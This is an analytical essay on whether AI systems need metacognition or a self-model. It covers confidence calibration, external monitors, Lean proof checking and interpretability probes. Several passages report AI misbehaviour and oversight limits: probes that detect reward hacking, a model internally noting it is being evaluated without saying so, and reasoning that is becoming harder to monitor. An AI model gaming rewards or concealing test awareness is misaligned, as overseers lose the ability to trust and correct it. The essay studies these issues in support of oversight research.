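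On their account, a system uses metacognition to find missing information, settle conflicts between rules of thumb, and notice when a strategy has produced nonsense. They expect a system that can do this to be better at handling unfamiliar situations, explaining itself and cooperating with people. They also expect it to be safer, because well-calibrated confidence would direct attention to the most likely risks and a self-model would help the system anticipate its own failures.

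The argument about confidence fits the experiments in which people used their confidence to decide when to stop, look again or change an answer. The argument for self-models is less convincing. A medical system needs to take into account that it hasn't seen a patient's scans, but that is a fact about the case, and its operators could supply it without telling the system anything about what it is. Johnson and colleagues also note that people with wise metacognition care more about the common good, but this is a correlation in humans, and whatever produces it may be missing from a machine.

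The two papers, which share Bengio as an author, conflict less than they appear to. Both advocate systems that estimate their own reliability. They disagree about whether a system should also have a model of itself. Johnson and colleagues consider a self-model a benefit, while Scientist AI is deliberately designed without one.

### From patients to machines

The human evidence might seem to support designs like these. Someone could argue as follows:

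1. Self-monitoring can fail while accuracy stays normal.
2. What is true of brains here is also true of AI systems.
3. Normal accuracy is enough for competence.
4. Losing self-monitoring means losing the self-model.

If all four premises held, a competent AI system could do without a self-model.

Fleming's prefrontal patients kept some insight, as did the monkeys and the volunteers in the stimulation experiments. These studies therefore support only the claim that accuracy can survive a reduction in self-monitoring on short tasks.

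The second premise is doubtful for two reasons. A language model has no obvious equivalent of the tissue that Lak's team silenced in rats, and engineers don't have to copy brains. A pocket calculator does arithmetic without estimating whether it is right, so we don't need evidence from brain-damaged patients to know that a machine can perform without self-monitoring. That evidence also can't show whether a machine that learns many different tasks could do so.

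The third premise is false for most long tasks. In the ten-step example, losing the ability to catch errors cut the success rate from 60% to 35%, even though the first attempt at each step was as accurate as before.

The fourth is the weakest. The experiments tested whether people and animals could tell which of their answers were right, not whether they knew what they themselves were or what situation they were in. Fleming's patients followed instructions, used the rating scale and judged their own memory normally, and nothing suggests that they had lost track of who they were. Conversely, a weather program can give a 70% chance of rain on days when it rains 70% of the time without containing any information about being a program.

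| | Estimates whether its answers are right | Has a self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Fleming's prefrontal patients, judging dots | Poorly | Presumably |
| Well-calibrated weather program | Yes | No |
| Byrnes's oracle, as proposed | Gives probabilities | No |
| Scientist AI, as proposed | Yes | No |
| The wise machine of Johnson and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

Current AI systems can have a self-model that has little to do with confidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) found cases in which the language model Claude internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not say so. A model could recognise a test and still be very bad at judging which of its answers were correct.

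The two kinds of self-knowledge overlap somewhat. "This system is bad at long multiplication" describes the system and helps predict its errors. Byrnes's strictest version, which would isolate the world-model from all information about its own processing, might therefore damage self-monitoring. The damage could be small for ordinary questions, because language models' errors seem to be predictable mostly from how hard the question is, which a system can learn to judge without a self-model.

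### What an engineer could remove

A system that weighs evidence already has information about its own reliability. Suppose a witness who is right 90% of the time says a car turned left, and another who is right 60% of the time says it turned right. If the witnesses are independent and both directions were equally likely beforehand, the first report gives odds of 9 to 1 for left and the second gives 1.5 to 1 for right. Combining them gives 6 to 1 for left, so the same calculation produces both the answer and a confidence of about 86% in it.

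Deleting the 86% would not change the answer "left", but it would matter if a third witness then said "right". If that witness is right 80% of the time, their testimony favors "right" by only 4 to 1, so the system should stay with "left". At 95%, it favors "right" by 19 to 1, so the system should switch. A system that had kept only the word "left" would have to rely on how often its answers are usually correct.

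Training by prediction also rewards accurate confidence. The usual penalty for a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what actually came next. If a guess is right with probability q and the system gives it probability p, with no third possibility, the average penalty is

$$L(p) = -\big[\,q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

For a guess that is right 80% of the time, the average log loss is 0.69 if the system assigns it a probability of 50%, 0.93 at 99%, and 0.50, the lowest possible value, at 80%. Training a program the way Byrnes proposed would therefore push it to match its probabilities to its accuracy from the start.

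So an engineer can't remove all the information about reliability without harming the answers. But the engineer can keep the system from using that information after it answers, for example by never asking for a confidence rating, not letting it decline a question, or giving it no chance to revise. Adding noise at the read-out has the same effect in the models of human confidence.

Training on long tasks would probably restore a system's use of information about which of its steps are doubtful. If the system is rewarded only for finished work, any change that makes it recheck doubtful steps more often than sound ones will raise its reward. The system already has this information, so training only needs to connect it to the decision to recheck. Researchers could test this by blocking the connection in a model, training one copy on long tasks and another on single questions, and then checking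 whether the first copy rechecked mainly its wrong answers. If it did, the removal would last only until the model was trained on long tasks.

The two safety proposals largely avoid them. Byrnes's 2019 proposal fixed the training data in advance, froze the model after training and allowed it only to output answers. Scientist AI's answers are also meant to depend only on the question and the world model. People must then do the work between questions, and Byrnes counted the need for a human in the loop as a disadvantage of oracles.

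Keeping a self-model out is harder in a different way, because information leaks. Byrnes imagined marking some variables as world-model and others as self-knowledge, and preventing the two from mixing. But a computer might take longer to read a 1 from memory than a 0, and a program with access to those timings could learn something about its own hardware. Filtering the training data wouldn't be reliable either. Another reader of the 2019 proposal had worked at an advertising company that removed personal details from customer records to meet European legal standards. The company later found that it could still narrow any customer's identity down to about three people.

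### Putting the monitor outside

An AI system could also rely on an external monitor to judge its answers. Observer A answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, and had high confidence in 54 of the correct answers and 6 of the errors. If a monitor sorted another system's answers equally well, it would accept 60, of which 54 would be right. Accuracy would be 90% among the accepted answers, compared with 80% overall. This would work even if the system's own confidence were as useless as observer B's.

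This is selective answering, in which a system releases only the answers that pass some test. If a is the performer's accuracy, and H₂ and F₂ are the shares of correct answers and errors that the monitor accepts, then

$$\text{accuracy of accepted answers} = \frac{a\,H_2}{a\,H_2 + (1-a)\,F_2}$$

If the performer gets 80% of questions right (a = 0.8), and the monitor accepts 67.5% of the right answers (H₂ = 0.675) and 30% of the wrong ones (F₂ = 0.30), then 90% of the accepted answers are right. If the questions get harder and the performer's accuracy drops to 50%, the same monitor accepts about 49 answers in 100, and only 69% of those are right. To judge how likely an accepted answer is to be right, a person needs to know how hard the questions were.

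The monitor also rejects 40 answers, 26 of which were correct. If a human expert who is right 95% of the time answers those 40 questions instead, the total rises to 92 correct out of 100. This is a good trade-off for separate questions, but a less good one for work with many steps. In a ten-step task, the expert would have to step in four times on average, and all ten steps would pass without help only about 0.6% of the time.

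Johnson and colleagues think machines need metacognition, but they don't insist that all of it be in the part that does the task. Some of the monitors they suggest are external or partly external. A system could pause and seek outside verification when its confidence falls below a threshold, a separate "auditor" module could criticise its answers, or independently trained systems could cross-examine each other.

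An outside model may be able to monitor a language model's work almost as well as the model itself could, since language models seem to have little private information about their own errors. The greater danger is that models tend to fail on the same questions, so a monitor may well approve a mistake it would have made itself.

Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI as an external monitor for AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. They say that the monitor must be at least as capable as the agent, and that it should be stricter when it is unsure. For example, if the limit was a 1% chance of harm, the monitor should block an action with an estimated 0.5% chance if the chance could plausibly be as high as 3%. The monitor must therefore assess how reliable its own estimate is, so the agent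 can work without self-monitoring only because the monitor has that ability.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate anything. Lean, for example, is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system can write out a full proof, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows. A model that can't tell which of its proofs are right could produce thousands of attempts, and Lean would accept only the valid ones.

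In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a release of results from an internal model. The release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 14 others had needed repairs by 10 October, but adds that this is normal in frontier mathematics.

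More than half of the papers therefore had no such check, even though their subject suits formal checking better than almost any other. Lean can't check a diagnosis or a piece of tax advice unless somebody first states precisely what "correct" means.

Even in mathematics, someone has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that version, but it would accept a proof of a true statement that differed from the one in the paper. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only a corollary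 from the paper, so Lean hasn't confirmed the proof of the conjecture. According to Xena, there is no reason to think the remaining statements are wrong, but nobody has checked them all.

Checking a statement can be a lot of work. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. Running the check can also require a powerful computer. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile the 13 million lines of Lean code that the AI company Anthropic produced for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

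Lean thus completely takes over one part of self-monitoring, checking whether the argument is valid. Somebody else still has to judge whether the system has answered the question that people meant to ask.

### Reading the monitor's evidence from inside the model

When nobody can formally check a model's work, a monitor can read the model's internal activity. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's researchers trained probes to detect this signal. As with probes for confidence, the model itself may not use the information. The monitor sits outside the model but relies on evidence from inside it, so a design that removed the information would also disable the monitor.

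A probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect. The method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on Claude is more open-ended. One language model describes a snapshot of internal activity in writing, and a second model tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the two models when the reconstruction is close to the original. It does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so although they became more informative during training, the team confirmed its findings with other methods.

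A model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what it does. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and use tools that inspect internal activity directly.

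An outside system could eventually hold something like a model's self-model as well. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training one AI system on many experiments on another, until it can answer questions about how the second one behaves. People could ask, for example, whether the second model's written reasoning led to its answer or was added afterwards. This is still a plan, but if it worked, detailed knowledge of a model would be held in a separate system, where the model itself couldn't necessarily use it.

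### When the verdict goes back

Suppose the external monitor, which so far has only filtered answers, also sends the rejected ones back for another try. If observer B is the performer and the monitor is as sensitive as observer A's confidence, the monitor accepts 54 correct answers. If 80% of the 40 repeats are right, the total is 86 correct answers. Observer A got the same result alone by repeating every low-confidence answer.

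Like A, the pair now judges its own answers and uses those judgements to improve them, so the pair as a whole monitors itself even though the performer does not. Calling the monitor "external" describes only where it is, and it would be odd to say that a company doesn't check its own work just because the checking happens in a different office.

The feedback may not defeat the purpose if the aim was to avoid a self-model. The performer could be told "Step 7 of this draft is wrong" without being told whose draft it is, and could correct it as it would a stranger's. Byrnes suggested improving the oracle itself in a similar way, by showing it a description of such a system and asking how scientists might make it better.

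Feedback is more of a problem if the aim is to keep the judging out of the performer. Every verdict labels one of the performer's answers as right or wrong, and Xiao's team used this kind of data to train models to predict correctness. A performer that kept learning from thousands of verdicts would probably start to predict them, and would then have its own monitor. Engineers could prevent this by freezing the performer and erasing its memory after each question, much as the two safety proposals recommend.

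On a long task, though, the performer needs a record of what it has tried and what went wrong. That record describes the performer's own actions and their effects, so it could be the beginning of a self-model. Byrnes thought that a self-unaware system would immediately start to model itself if it acted in the world instead of only answering questions, and knew of no way to prevent this.
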